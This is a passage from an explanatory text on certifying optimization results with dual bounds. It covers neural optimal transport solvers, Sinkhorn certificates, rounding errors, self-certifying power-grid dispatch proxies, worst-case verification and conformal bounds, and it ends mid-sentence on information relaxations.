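Researchers in machine learning often work with continuous distributions, such as the distribution of all photographs of faces. The prices are then functions, which a neural network can represent. A common method uses one network as the source potential $\varphi$, obtains the destination potential $\psi$ as its c-transform, and trains the network to raise the dual value. For each destination, the c-transform requires a minimum over infinitely many possible sources. Some early solvers instead took the minimum over only the sources in the current training batch.

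*Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?* (Korotin, Genevay and colleagues, 2021) explains that taking the minimum over a batch overestimates the true minimum and biases the potentials. Training makes the error worse because it rewards anything that raises the reported value, including constraint violations at points outside the batch.

To measure the errors, Korotin and colleagues needed problems with known solutions. They used a theorem that, for squared-distance costs, the gradient of a convex function is the optimal map from a source distribution to the distribution it produces. They could therefore choose the solution first and construct the destination distribution from it. Their error measure is the mean squared distance between the learned and true maps, as a percentage of the destination distribution's variance. A map that sends every point to the mean of the destination distribution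 scores 100%.

| Dimensions | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over a batch | 0.1% | 3.1% | 12.0% | 19.0% | 22.5% |
| Separate minimisation for each point | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Best linear map between Gaussian approximations | 14.1% | 27.3% | 55.3% | 63.6% | 67.4% |

In two dimensions the shortcut does no visible harm, but in 256 dimensions its error is almost nine times that of the solver that minimises properly. On face images, the batch method's error was 46% to 48%. Korotin and colleagues caution that their construction may slightly favour solvers with convex networks, one of which is in the second row. The percentages measure error in the learned map, so they don't show how much each solver overstated the dual value.

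Another solver in the same tests had an error of 88.2% in 256 dimensions but performed well when the researchers used it to train an image generator. So success in an application is weak evidence that a solver's potentials are right.

Later solvers commonly train a second network to propose the minimising point. The value at that point can't be below the true minimum, so an imperfectly trained network can only overestimate the minimum, just as searching only a batch does.

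Even perfect training may not produce a usable plan. *Overcoming Fake Solutions in Semi-Dual Neural Optimal Transport* (Choi, Choi and Kwon, 2025) shows that the training problem can have spurious solutions, in which the potential is optimal but the map is wrong. In one example, the supply lies evenly along a horizontal segment from −1 to 1, and the demand lies evenly along a vertical segment of the same length through its midpoint. With half the squared distance as the cost, every map that meets the demand has a total cost of 1/3. Sending all the supply to the midpoint also solves the training problem, with a total cost of only 1/6, but it leaves the rest of the vertical segment with nothing.

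The clinic example has the same ambiguity. At the optimal prices, the routes from A to X and Z and from B to Y and Z have no slack. Any map that uses only these routes scores perfectly on the training objective, including one that sends all of A's stock to X and all of B's to Y. That plan costs 270 and leaves Z with nothing. The bound of 420 is still valid, and the cost falls below it because the plan is infeasible.

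Choi and colleagues prove that, for the squared-distance cost, an optimal potential determines the right map if the supply puts no mass on sets of lower dimension than the surrounding space, such as lines in a plane. A finite list of depots never satisfies this condition. To address this, they add noise to the supply and reduce it during training. On a 16-dimensional version of the crossed segments, this lowered the mismatch between the map's output and the demand from 4.97 to 0.59, but in 256 dimensions only from 84.91 to 63.36. In another 256-dimensional test, an auditor who checked only the transport cost would have approved the existing method, because it got the cost right to within 0.04 even though its mismatch with the demand was 62.

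### Why sampled points prove nothing about a continuum

The auditor can compare every pair on a finite list, but any finite set of checks on a continuum leaves gaps where the price functions could take any values.

Suppose stock and patients are both spread evenly along a road of length 1, and the cost of transport is the distance travelled. Nothing needs to move, so the optimal cost is 0. Now suppose a network outputs a source price that is 0 at the eleven checkpoints 0, 0.1, ..., 1 and rises linearly to 1 midway between neighbouring checkpoints. The auditor computes the destination prices by minimising over the checkpoints only, so each equals the distance to the nearest checkpoint, and they average 0.025. These prices pass every comparison in which the source is a checkpoint, but the source price averages 0.5, so the claimed lower bound is 0.525 when the true optimum is 0.

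To rule out invalid prices between checkpoints, the auditor needs a proven limit on the steepness of the cost and price functions. *A Neural JKO Scheme for Hellinger–Kantorovich Gradient Flows via Monge-Growth Pairs* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the correction for a related problem in which mass may also appear or disappear. Let $L$ be the sum of the greatest steepnesses of the cost and the given price function, and let $h$ be the greatest distance from any point to its nearest checkpoint. Between checkpoints, the quantity to be minimised can be at most $Lh$ lower than at the nearest checkpoint. Subtracting $Lh$ from the sampled minimum therefore restores validity everywhere.

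On the road, $L$ is 1 + 20 = 21 and $h$ is 0.05, so the auditor must subtract 1.05. Her bound falls to −0.525, which is valid but useless. With 1,001 checkpoints she would subtract only 0.0105. Adding checkpoints works on a road, but in 256 dimensions, a grid with just eleven points along each axis would have more than $10^{266}$ points.

Even when the prices are valid, the bound in a continuous problem can be uncertain. It is the average of one price function over the supply plus the average of the other over the demand, and random samples only estimate these averages. Seo and colleagues therefore require rigorous control of these integrals as well as the prices.

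Tarasov, Mokrov and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Learning Perspective on Semi-Dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers*, prove that enough samples and suitable networks make the expected error of a neural solver's learned map arbitrarily small. The theorem applies to exact solutions of the training problem, and nobody can guarantee that a particular training run has found one. It gives researchers a reason to expect the method to work, but an auditor can't use it to approve a particular set of prices.

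### Prices that are valid by construction

An exact c-transform turns any guess at the depot prices into a valid set of prices. For finite lists, the safest arrangement is therefore to let the network supply only that guess and to complete the set with the transform. If the network set B's price at 1,000, the bound would be −29,570, which is valid but useless. Dual Lagrangian Learning, a method for training networks to produce dual bounds, uses the same kind of completion for other optimization problems.

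Park, Gelphman and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Neural Optimal Transport via Fixed-Point Optimization*, apply this idea to continuous distributions with a squared-distance cost. They represent the source potential as $-g$, where $g$ is a convex function computed by a network. The price at a destination $z$ is then the minimum over $y$ of

$$F(y)=\tfrac12\|y-z\|^2+g(y).$$

This function has a single minimum, which the program approaches in small steps. At the exact minimum, the prices are valid by construction. But the program stops after a fixed number of steps, so the value it reaches is generally slightly too high.

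Convexity makes this error easy to repair. Let $r$ be the gradient of $F$ at the point $\tilde y$ where the program stopped. Then for every $y$,

$$F(y)\ge F(\tilde y)+r\cdot(y-\tilde y)+\tfrac12\|y-\tilde y\|^2\ge F(\tilde y)-\tfrac12\|r\|^2.$$

Subtracting $\tfrac12\|r\|^2$ from the computed value thus gives a valid price. For example, take $g(y)=\tfrac12y^2$ and $z=2$, for which the true minimum is 1. Starting from $y=2$ and moving by a quarter of the gradient each time, the program computes values of 2, 1.25 and 1.0625, which are all too high. The corrected values are 0, 0.75 and 0.9375, which are safe because they are below 1, and they soon come close to it. The correction is valid only if $g$ is convex, so the design of the network has to guarantee convexity.

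*Neural Dual Bounds* (Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) builds validity into the network's output for a different problem, finding the most probable combination of values in a statistical model. This is a maximization problem, so the dual bound is an upper bound. The method splits the model into overlapping groups of variables, maximizes each group's score separately, and adds up the results. The total may exceed the true maximum because two groups can reach their highest scores with different values for a variable they share.

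Suppose two groups share one yes-or-no variable. The first scores 5 for yes and 0 for no, and the second scores 0 for yes and 4 for no. The highest combined score is 5, but adding each group's separate maximum gives a ceiling of 9. The network can lower this ceiling by moving points between the groups. If it takes 4 from the first group's score for yes and adds 4 to the second's, the separate maxima become 1 and 4, and the ceiling is 5. If it instead takes 10 from the second group's score for yes and adds 10 to the first's, the ceiling rises to 19, which is loose but still valid. Any such move keeps the ceiling valid because it doesn't change the combined score when both groups use the same answer.

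The guarantee therefore holds for trained, untrained and adversarial networks, and training affects only how tight the bound is. Vyas and colleagues contrast this with calibrated bounds, which add a safety margin estimated from past cases and still fail at some chosen rate. In their experiments with a single added constraint, 36% of the queries used a multiplier outside the range covered in training. Their bounds became looser on those queries but remained valid, whereas a calibrated margin might have failed.

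The bounds are also quick to compute. On a standard processor, the network took 0.23 to 0.39 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 to 131 milliseconds for a single iteration of the conventional optimiser. Starting the optimiser from the network's output helped on some models but not on others. After ten iterations, the average gap to the best bound of this type was 1.88 without the network and 0.38 with it on one image-segmentation model, but 2.70 without it and 2.71 with it on one grid model. Vyas and colleagues expect the construction to extend to minimum-cost flow, a family of problems that includes transport, but they didn't test it there.

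### A certificate from an unfinished calculation

The Sinkhorn algorithm is a standard way of finding approximate transport plans on a large scale. It adds a term to the objective that favours spreading shipments out, with a strength $\varepsilon$ called the temperature. Each source then has a positive factor $u_i$ and each destination a positive factor $v_j$, and together they define the plan

$$P_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-c_{ij}/\varepsilon}\,v_j.$$

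The algorithm alternately rescales the factors to correct the totals at the sources and at the destinations. Until it converges, at least one set of totals is slightly wrong.

Chin and Schiffer (2026), in *Annealed Sinkhorn with Momentum*, show how to read valid prices off the factors at any stage. They set

$$f_i=\varepsilon\log u_i,\qquad g_j=-\varepsilon\log\sum_k u_k\,e^{-c_{kj}/\varepsilon}.$$

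Substituting these into the validity rule gives

$$f_i+g_j-c_{ij}=\varepsilon\log\frac{u_i\,e^{-c_{ij}/\varepsilon}}{\sum_k u_k\,e^{-c_{kj}/\varepsilon}}=\varepsilon\log\frac{P_{ij}}{\sum_k P_{kj}}.$$

The last fraction is the share of destination $j$'s deliveries that comes from source $i$. No share exceeds 1, so the logarithm is never positive and the prices are valid. This holds even if the totals are wrong or the algorithm never converges. Chin and Schiffer disclose that generative AI supplied critical ingredients for their proofs, but a reader can verify this one in a few minutes without trusting anyone.

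The formula for $g_j$ is a smoothed version of the c-transform that never exceeds the exact minimum, so the lower bound it gives is still valid. For the clinics, with depot prices of 0 and −1, the bound is about 393 at a temperature of 1 and 418 at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 420 from the exact minimum.

The unfinished plan also needs repair, since a plan with the wrong totals may cost less than any feasible one. Chin and Schiffer start from a plan in which each source ships the right amount, then redirect the surplus from destinations that receive too much to those that receive too little. If the surplus is $\delta$, this adds at most $\delta$ times the difference between the highest and lowest unit costs. This gives an upper limit $U$ on the repaired plan's cost. Since no feasible plan costs less than the dual bound $D$, the repaired plan's loss is at most $U-D$.

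They tested the method on colour transfer, which recolours one image with the palette of another by treating every pixel as a source or a destination. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, $U$ was 0.0497 and $D$ was 0.0489 after 24 minutes on one graphics processor, a gap of 1.59% of $U$. For images of about ten million pixels each, with a hundred trillion possible routes between them, the gaps were 2.41% in one direction and 2.80% in the other, and each run took about 35 hours. The program never stored the plan, which would not have fitted in memory.

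The prices don't depend on the plan being evaluated, so the same bound can certify a competitor's plan. On the smaller images, a rival solver took 3.5 hours and produced a plan costing 0.0507. Chin and Schiffer's bound implies that this plan costs at most about 3.7% more than the optimum.

Proving a plan is good can take much longer than finding it. On a benchmark of 450 smaller problems whose optimal costs were known, the basic version of the method typically needed five or six times as many iterations to certify a loss of at most 0.01 as to achieve it. Part of the delay may come from the smoothing, which can lower each destination's price by up to $\varepsilon$ times the logarithm of the number of sources. In the largest run, that is at most about 0.0002, out of a gap of about 0.00025. An exact c-transform at the end would take one more pass over the pairs and could raise the bound but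 not lower it.

The guarantee covers the repaired plan, but the published images come from the unrepaired one, which Chin and Schiffer used because its totals were very nearly right. The difference hardly matters for pictures, but an agency that ships medicine should dispatch the plan that the guarantee covers.

### Rounding

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually round. Chin and Schiffer state that they proved their certificate only in exact arithmetic. Their colour-transfer experiments used single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, and they did not bound the resulting error in the certificate. In the worst case, adding ten million numbers one after another at this precision could produce an error of more than half the total. Actual errors are normally far smaller, and the reported gaps are probably about right, but a certificate is supposed to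 provide a guarantee.

Rounding can make a checker reject valid prices or accept invalid ones. In ordinary double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a checker would reject valid prices of 0.1 and 0.2 on a route that costs 0.3. It would accept prices of 1 and $10^{-17}$ on a route that costs 1, because the sum rounds to 1. A single violation of that size is harmless, and if the largest violation is known, the earlier formula gives the amount by which to lower the bound.

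For a problem like the agency's, using whole numbers avoids the issue. The auditor can state costs in cents, round each depot's price down to a whole cent, and compute the clinics' prices with an exact c-transform. Every result is then a whole number of cents, which a computer can add and compare without error. Rounding the depot prices lowers the bound by less than one cent for each of the 80 units in stock, or less than 0.80 in all. If she started from optimal prices, the bound would still be above 419.20, which is enough to pass the policy's plan at 5%.

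Tolerances for the totals need more care, because a dishonest producer can exploit them. Suppose the stock system records 30.01 units at depot A, and the checker accepts plans whose totals are within 0.01 of the records. The vendor adds 2,000 to both depot prices and subtracts 2,000 from all three clinic prices. The sum on each route stays the same, so the prices pass all six comparisons. But recorded supply now exceeds demand by 0.01, so the changes no longer cancel in the bound, which rises by 20 to 440 and makes the policy's wasteful plan appear optimal.

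The auditor can require exact totals or subtract the tolerance times the absolute value of each price. This deduction is 0.18 with the original prices and 99.82 with the vendor's.

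## Certifying one decision or the whole policy: power-grid dispatch

The auditor's prices proved that one plan, for one day's stocks and orders, cost at most 4.8% more than necessary. The agency has a larger decision to make, because it wants to know whether it can leave the policy running. It could ask for any of three things:

- proof that today's plan is within 5% of the cheapest one, renewed each morning before the trucks leave;
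- proof that the policy stays within 5% for every combination of stocks and orders in a stated range;
- evidence that the policy stays within 5% on most days, say 99 in 100, provided that future days resemble past ones.

Dual prices show directly whether one day's dispatch is optimal. Certifying the policy over a whole range of conditions requires working out what it would do in situations that haven't arisen yet. A claim about most days also requires an assumption about the future, which no calculation can confirm.

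### One set of prices for many days

Suppose clinic Y orders 5 units fewer and clinic Z orders 5 more. The unit costs haven't changed, so the old prices are still valid, and the bound becomes −50 + 80 + 100 + 315 = 445. The agency can meet the new orders by sending 20 units from A to X, 10 from A to Z, 25 from B to Y and 25 from B to Z. This plan costs 445, which equals the bound from the old prices, so it is optimal.

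The same prices can certify a simple policy for a range of orders. The stocks and X's order stay fixed, while Y and Z split the other 60 units in any way that leaves Y with at most 50. Under the policy, A sends 20 units to X and 10 to Z, while B fills Y's order and sends the rest of its stock to Z. The shipments are never negative, their totals always match the stocks and orders, and they use only routes without slack, so the policy is optimal for every such split. The auditor has proved this without solving any of the individual problems.

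If Y orders 55 units and Z orders 5, which is outside that range, depot B can't supply all of Y's order. The cheapest plan then costs 305, but the old prices give only 295.

A fall in costs can make the bound false. With the original orders, suppose a new road cuts the B-to-Z cost from 8 to 7. The cheapest plan now costs 400, but the old prices still give a bound of 420. They are no longer valid because the prices for B and Z add up to 8, more than the route's new cost. A c-transform that keeps the depot prices lowers Z's price to 8 and gives a valid bound of 390. If costs only rise, the old prices remain valid, though the bound may become loose.

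The auditor could certify this policy because she could see which routes it would use for every order. With a neural network, she can either check each decision as the network makes it or analyse its behaviour over the whole range of orders. Researchers have tried both on electricity grids.

### Dispatching power

Economic dispatch means deciding how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. Generators have minimum and maximum outputs, and transmission lines can carry only limited power. The usual model, called DC optimal power flow, treats the flow on each line as a weighted sum of the power entering and leaving the grid at each location. This makes the problem a linear program, but the model leaves out voltage limits, reactive power and the energy lost in the lines.

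*End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) reports that this linear model underlies most electricity markets, especially in the United States. A solver typically takes a few seconds per problem. But an operator who wants to assess risk in real time may have to simulate about a thousand scenarios, each with hundreds of dispatch problems, and needs all the answers within seconds. Optimization proxies are meant to provide that speed. However, the grid typically changes every hour, as generators start or stop and operators switch lines, so a proxy may need frequent retraining.

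Suppose a small grid has a demand of 100 units. A cheap generator can produce up to 60 units at 20 per unit, and an expensive one can produce up to 80 units at 50 per unit. The best dispatch runs the cheap generator at full output and takes the other 40 units from the expensive one, for a total cost of 1,200 + 2,000 = 3,200.

A neural network might propose outputs of 59 and 31, which fall 10 units short. Adding a penalty for such errors during training makes them smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck therefore add a repair layer, a fixed formula that corrects the network's output. When the total is too low, every generator moves the same fraction of the way towards its maximum:

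$$\eta=\frac{D-\sum_g p_g}{\sum_g\bar p_g-\sum_g p_g}.$$

Here $D$ is the demand, $p_g$ is the proposed output of generator $g$ and $\bar p_g$ is its maximum. The generators in the example have 1 + 49 = 50 units of spare capacity, so $\eta$ is 10/50 = 0.2 and the repaired outputs are 59.2 and 40.8. Each generator moves only part of the way to its maximum, so none can exceed it, and the total rises by exactly the shortfall. If the proposed total exceeds demand, the layer moves every generator towards its minimum in the same way. The repaired dispatch costs 3,224, which is 24 (0.75%) more than the optimum.

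### Completing the prices

To find that loss without solving the problem, the operator needs a dual bound. The small grid has one main price, $\lambda$, for a unit of power. A generator with unit cost $c_g$ gains $\lambda-c_g$ on each unit it sells, so its profit is at most $\bar p_g\max(0,\lambda-c_g)$. In any feasible dispatch, customers pay $\lambda D$ in total, and this equals the generators' costs plus their profits. The costs must therefore be at least

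$$\lambda D-\sum_g\bar p_g\max(0,\lambda-c_g).$$

At a price of 50 the bound is 5,000 − 30 × 60 = 3,200, which is exact. At 49.5 it is 3,180, and at 60 it is only 2,800. Every price gives a valid bound, so an operator can safely let a neural network choose the price.

Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, extend this idea to a large class of convex problems. Their network predicts some of the dual variables, and a separate calculation fills in the rest, as the c-transform does in transport. They prove that a valid completion exists if the remaining constraints, taken alone, have a strictly feasible solution and keep the cost at the predicted prices bounded below. The best completion gives the strongest bound available for the network's predictions. When every decision variable has a finite minimum and maximum, as a generator's output does, a short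 formula like the one above gives this completion.

Training raises the average value of the completed bound, so the network needs no solved examples. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) treats how to certify learned solutions as a fundamental question and gives Dual Lagrangian Learning as a representative answer.

On linear problems with 5 to 30 main constraints, the completed bound fell short of the optimum by an average of 0.07% to 1.93%, and by 3.31% at most. Applying an existing general-purpose method to the dual problem gave average shortfalls of 20% to 275%. The new method's worst cases were worse on a nonlinear production-planning problem, where the shortfall in one set of tests averaged 1.03% but reached 21.68%. With that bound, an optimal plan would appear to cost up to 28% too much.

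### Testing the gap and falling back on a solver

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) combines a learned dispatch, learned prices and a conventional solver. Its program handles each pattern of demand as follows.

1. One network proposes an output within the limits of each generator, and the repair layer makes the total equal the demand.
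2. The program calculates the flow on every line and charges a penalty for any overload. Adding the penalties to the generation costs gives the total cost of the dispatch.
3. Another network proposes a price for power and a price for each line. Dual Lagrangian Learning completes the prices and gives a lower bound.
4. The program subtracts the bound from the cost and divides the difference by the bound. If the result is within the user's tolerance, it returns the dispatch.
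5. Otherwise, it sends the problem to a conventional solver and returns the solver's answer.

The true percentage loss is unknown because its denominator is the unknown optimum. Dividing by a positive lower bound on the optimum instead cannot make the percentage smaller, so a dispatch that passes the test is within the tolerance.

Suppose the second network outputs a price of 49.5 for the small grid. The dispatch costs 3,224 and the bound is 3,180, so the test gives a gap of 1.38%. The dispatch passes at a tolerance of 2% but fails at 1%, although its true loss is only 0.75%. When it fails, the solver has to run, which a slightly better price would have avoided.

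The researchers train both networks by reducing the duality gap, which the program can calculate without knowing the optimum. They can therefore generate new demand patterns continually instead of preparing solved examples. A full training run uses about 100 million patterns, each only once. In one variant, training counts only the part of the gap above 1%, since users who tolerate a 1% gap gain nothing from a smaller one.

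The tests used three models of the European transmission system, with 1,354, 2,869 and 9,241 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). The largest has 1,445 generators and 16,049 lines. Each test batch contained 240,000 new demand patterns, enough to simulate every hour of one day under 10,000 scenarios. The table shows how many times faster the hybrid was than the solver alone.

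| Grid | Training objective | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | Whole gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 buses | Gap above 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 buses | Whole gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 buses | Gap above 1% | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 buses | Whole gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 buses | Gap above 1% | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

On the largest grid, the solver alone took 711 seconds and the networks took 0.64 seconds. The hybrid was 925 times faster than the solver alone, so it took about 0.77 seconds. That left the solver time for only a few dozen average problems out of 240,000. The speed-up in the second row is only 1.9 because the 0.5% tolerance was stricter than the training target, so about half the work went back to the solver.

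These speed-ups compare networks on a high-end graphics processor with a solver whose work the researchers assumed would divide perfectly among 24 ordinary processor cores. They also exclude training, which took 70 minutes on the largest grid. Solving the whole batch conventionally took 12 minutes there, so the networks save time overall only after about six such batches, or about 19 on the smallest grid. The method suits people who solve the same kind of problem repeatedly, since the solver is faster for a single batch.

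Alternatively, the solver can start from the network's answer and finish the calculation itself. This also keeps the solver's guarantee, but according to Klamkin and colleagues, earlier work of this kind achieved speed-ups of only 2 to 25 times. Their own method gains speed by skipping the solver in most cases.

### What the dispatch guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the hybrid as a whole. The first network can still propose a terrible dispatch, but the gap test will catch it and the solver will replace it. The solver also returns prices, so the operator can check its answer with the same test.

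If demand drifts away from the patterns used in training, more dispatches will fail the test. The hybrid's answers will stay within the tolerance but take longer. In the worst case, every problem in the largest batch would go to the solver, which would again take 12 minutes. That delay would be a nuisance in a planning study, but it could make the answers useless to an operator who needs them within seconds.

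The guarantee also applies only to the linear model, in which line limits are soft. A dispatch may overload a line, but this incurs a penalty, which Klamkin and colleagues set at 150,000 per unit, high enough to deter almost any avoidable overload. American market operators also treat these limits as soft. Suppose the cheap generator in the small grid depends on a line that can carry only 50 units. The best dispatch then takes 50 units from each generator and costs 3,500. With a price of 50 for power and 30 for each unit of line capacity, the bound is 5,000 − 30 × 50 = 3,500, by the same reasoning as for the van between depot A and clinic X. The earlier dispatch of 59.2 and 40.8 would overload the line by 9.2 units and incur a penalty of 1.38 million. To pass at 1%, a dispatch could overload the line by no more than about 0.0002 units.

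When an overload is unavoidable, the penalty makes the percentage test much less informative. At a demand of 135, the expensive generator can supply only 80 units, so the cheap one must send at least 55 down a line built for 50. The best dispatch has generation costs of 5,100 and a penalty of 750,000. A tolerance of 1% then allows a loss of about 7,551, which is more than the entire generation cost. On a grid with more generators, a dispatch's generation cost could be more than double what is necessary and still pass. Klamkin and colleagues include high demand in their tests, but they don't report penalties and generation costs separately. An operator could reduce the problem by setting the tolerance as an amount of money instead of a percentage.

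### Searching for the worst case in advance

An operator without a solver on standby may want a guarantee before putting the network to work. In their 2024 study of optimization proxies, Chen and colleagues look for the input on which a trained network loses the most. If $X$ is the set of inputs to be covered, $f(x)$ the network's plan for input $x$, $c$ its cost and $\Phi(x)$ the lowest possible cost, the largest loss is

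$$\max_{x\in X}\ \big[c(x,f(x))-\Phi(x)\big].$$

This is hard to compute because $\Phi(x)$ is itself the answer to an optimization problem. An earlier method by Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis adds the conditions that make a plan optimal, which brings in many extra variables and constraints. Chen and colleagues drop these conditions and let the search choose any feasible plan $y$ for comparison:

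$$\max_{x\in X,\ y\ \text{feasible for}\ x}\ \big[c(x,f(x))-c(x,y)\big].$$

The shorter form is exact, even though the search can compare the network with a bad plan. Subtracting a bad plan's higher cost gives a smaller result, so the maximum is always the true loss. In the clinic example, comparing the policy's bill of 440 with the clerk's 467.50 gives −27.50, while comparing it with the optimal 420 gives 20. This reasoning does not depend on prices or linearity, so it also covers problems with indivisible items.

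The solver still has to represent the network in its search. Units in this study's networks output the larger of zero and their input. The solver gives each unit a yes-or-no variable and searches through the combinations. This work can grow very quickly with the size of the network and the range of inputs.

Chen and colleagues tested networks for grids of 57 to 1,354 buses. They let each customer's demand vary by 5% and also scaled total demand up or down by as much as 20%. On the 118-bus grid, the solver found the exact worst case in about a minute or less. The largest loss rose from $6,217 with no overall scaling to $69,109 with scaling of up to 20%. On the 300-bus grid, the solver needed about a minute with no scaling and almost three hours with scaling of up to 5%. It failed to finish within six hours for wider ranges, and it didn't finish for any range on the 1,354-bus grid.

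An unfinished search estimates the worst case poorly. On the 300-bus grid, the exact worst loss with scaling of up to 5% was $651,163. A range of 10% includes all the same inputs, so its worst loss must be at least as large, but a six-hour search found a loss of only about $597,000. On the 1,354-bus grid with the widest range, the largest loss found was about $579,000, and the solver could prove only that no loss exceeded $236 million.

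A faster search follows the slope of the estimated loss towards worse inputs. Chen and colleagues quickly estimate the optimal cost it needs by reusing old prices. When only demand changes, prices from a past problem still give a valid lower bound on that cost, as they did for the clinics. The researchers stored the solutions and prices of 50,000 past problems and used the highest bound as their estimate. With total demand scaled by up to 1% on the 300-bus grid, this search found a loss of $562,348 in 7 seconds. The exact method took 166 seconds to prove that the maximum was $564,263. The faster search can show that a network is bad, but finding only small losses doesn't prove the network is good, because the search may have missed a worse input.

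Chen and colleagues report the worst losses in dollars but don't give the average loss. Klamkin and colleagues cite the Chen study as evidence that a proxy with an average gap under 1% can have a worst-case gap above 100%. Overload penalties probably account for some of these extreme gaps, since a modest error in a generator's output can cost far more than the power itself.

According to Klamkin and colleagues, other verification studies, including *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024), also found that a proxy's worst-case performance is often orders of magnitude worse than its average. Developers can also use this kind of analysis during training. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses calculated bounds on the worst constraint violations as a training signal. It uses the nonlinear AC model of a grid, which includes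 the voltages and reactive power that the linear model omits. The training reduced worst-case violations by one to two orders of magnitude, and the researchers could verify networks for grids of up to 793 buses. Some violations remained, and the method doesn't yet cover limits on how fast generators can change their output between periods.

Klamkin and colleagues argue that screening networks by their worst case is too pessimistic, because a network may fail badly on a few inputs and work well on all the others. Their gap test keeps the good dispatches and replaces the rest. Retraining also makes advance verification difficult, because a proof applies only to the weights it checked. If the grid changes every hour and the network needs retraining, a proof that takes three hours arrives too late. Advance verification is still better when a late answer is as harmful as a bad one, because the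 gap test can detect a bad dispatch but can't supply a good one in time.

### Accepting a bound that usually holds

Certified bounds can be so loose that good decisions fail the test. Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence Through Conformal Prediction*, give tighter bounds that hold with a chosen probability. They start with an interval that must contain the optimal cost, running from the dual bound up to the cost of the network's dispatch. They then solve a set of past problems exactly to find how far they can shrink such intervals.

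Suppose the operator wants to be right 90% of the time and has 99 solved problems. The basic method, called conformal prediction, shrinks the intervals as far as it can while at least 90 of the 99 still contain the optimum. If the next problem comes from the same distribution, its interval contains the optimum with at least 90% probability. Li and colleagues try four ways of forming the intervals and keep the one with the smallest average width, which slightly weakens the guarantee. With 10,000 solved problems, the proven probability for this step is a little under 89%.

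On a 1,354-bus grid, the average interval width fell from 3.95% of the optimal cost to 1.04%, and about 90% of the new intervals contained the optimum. On a 118-bus grid, the average width fell from 0.28% to 0.10%.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all problems, so the rate can be much lower for some of them. An earlier version of the method shrank wide and narrow intervals by similar amounts, which could leave nothing of an interval that was already narrow. Among the 5% of problems with the narrowest certified intervals, it was right only about half the time. An operator who approved dispatches because their intervals looked narrow would have relied on the method where it was least reliable. The final version largely fixes this by leaving the narrowest intervals unchanged, but its guarantee is still an average.

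At 90% coverage, about 24,000 intervals in a batch of 240,000 could miss the optimum. The certified interval still limits how large each error can be. Li and colleagues want to help operators decide which problems to give more computing time, and an occasional mistake in that decision does little harm. An error rate of one in ten may be too high for approving a dispatch or a shipment of medicine.

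Certified gaps can also support a claim about most decisions, without solving any problem exactly. The health agency's auditor could draw 300 days at random from its records, run the policy on each and compare each day's bill with a dual bound. If the policy exceeded the 5% tolerance on more than 1% of the recorded days, the chance that all 300 would pass would be less than 5%. Passing all 300 is therefore strong evidence about days like those in the records, but not about an epidemic that the records don't contain.

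The dispatch results amount to a much larger test of this kind. On the 9,241-bus grid at a tolerance of 2%, the better hybrid was almost as fast as the networks alone, so nearly all of the 240,000 randomly generated cases must have passed. This is compatible with the huge worst-case losses that Chen and colleagues found for similar networks, because they searched deliberately for bad inputs, which even a very large random sample may miss.

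## Policies that must act before the future is known

The power-grid networks were given the demand for electricity before they set the generators. A policy that stocks clinics ahead of an epidemic, or sells airline seats months before departure, must act before demand is known. Even its best possible decision may turn out badly, and a plan made with hindsight will then look much better than anything the policy could have done.

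Suppose a trader has one unit to sell. A buyer offers 5 for it today. Tomorrow's price will be either 10 or 0, with equal probability. Selling today earns 5 and waiting earns 5 on average, so no policy can earn more than 5 on average. A trader who already knew tomorrow's price would wait if it was 10 and sell today if it was 0. That would earn 10 half the time and 5 the other half, or 7.5 on average.

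Because the goal is to maximise value, the dual gives an upper bound, here 7.5. The bound is valid because a policy that decides without seeing the future can't beat the best policy that sees it. But even the best policy without that foresight falls a third short of the bound. An auditor with a 5% tolerance would have to reject every possible policy, and more data wouldn't help, because the shortfall comes from a benchmark that assumes knowledge of the future.

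### Charging for foresight

In *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) let a hypothetical decision-maker see some or all of the future, then correct the benchmark by adding a penalty for using that knowledge. The penalty must not reduce the expected reward of any policy that acts without that knowledge.

In the example, a suitable penalty for waiting is tomorrow's price minus 5. A trader who waits pays 5 if the price turns out to be 10 and receives 5 if it turns out to be 0. A real trader can't tell which will happen, so the penalty averages zero whatever rule she follows. A clairvoyant who waits nets 5 in both cases, and she also gets 5 by selling today. The ceiling therefore falls from 7.5 to 5, which is what the best real policy can expect.

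The penalty doesn't have to be exact. The table shows what happens if the auditor applies only a fraction or a multiple of it.

| Share of the penalty | Clairvoyant's best result if the price is 10 | If the price is 0 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Every row gives a valid bound, just as every price for depot B gave a valid bound on the clinics' transport costs. At a share of 2, the refund is so large that the clairvoyant profits from waiting for a worthless price.

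The proof of weak duality takes one line. Write $\omega$ for a scenario (everything that chance will decide), $r(a,\omega)$ for the total reward from a sequence of actions $a$, and $z(a,\omega)$ for the total penalty. For any real policy $\pi$ whose average penalty is not positive,

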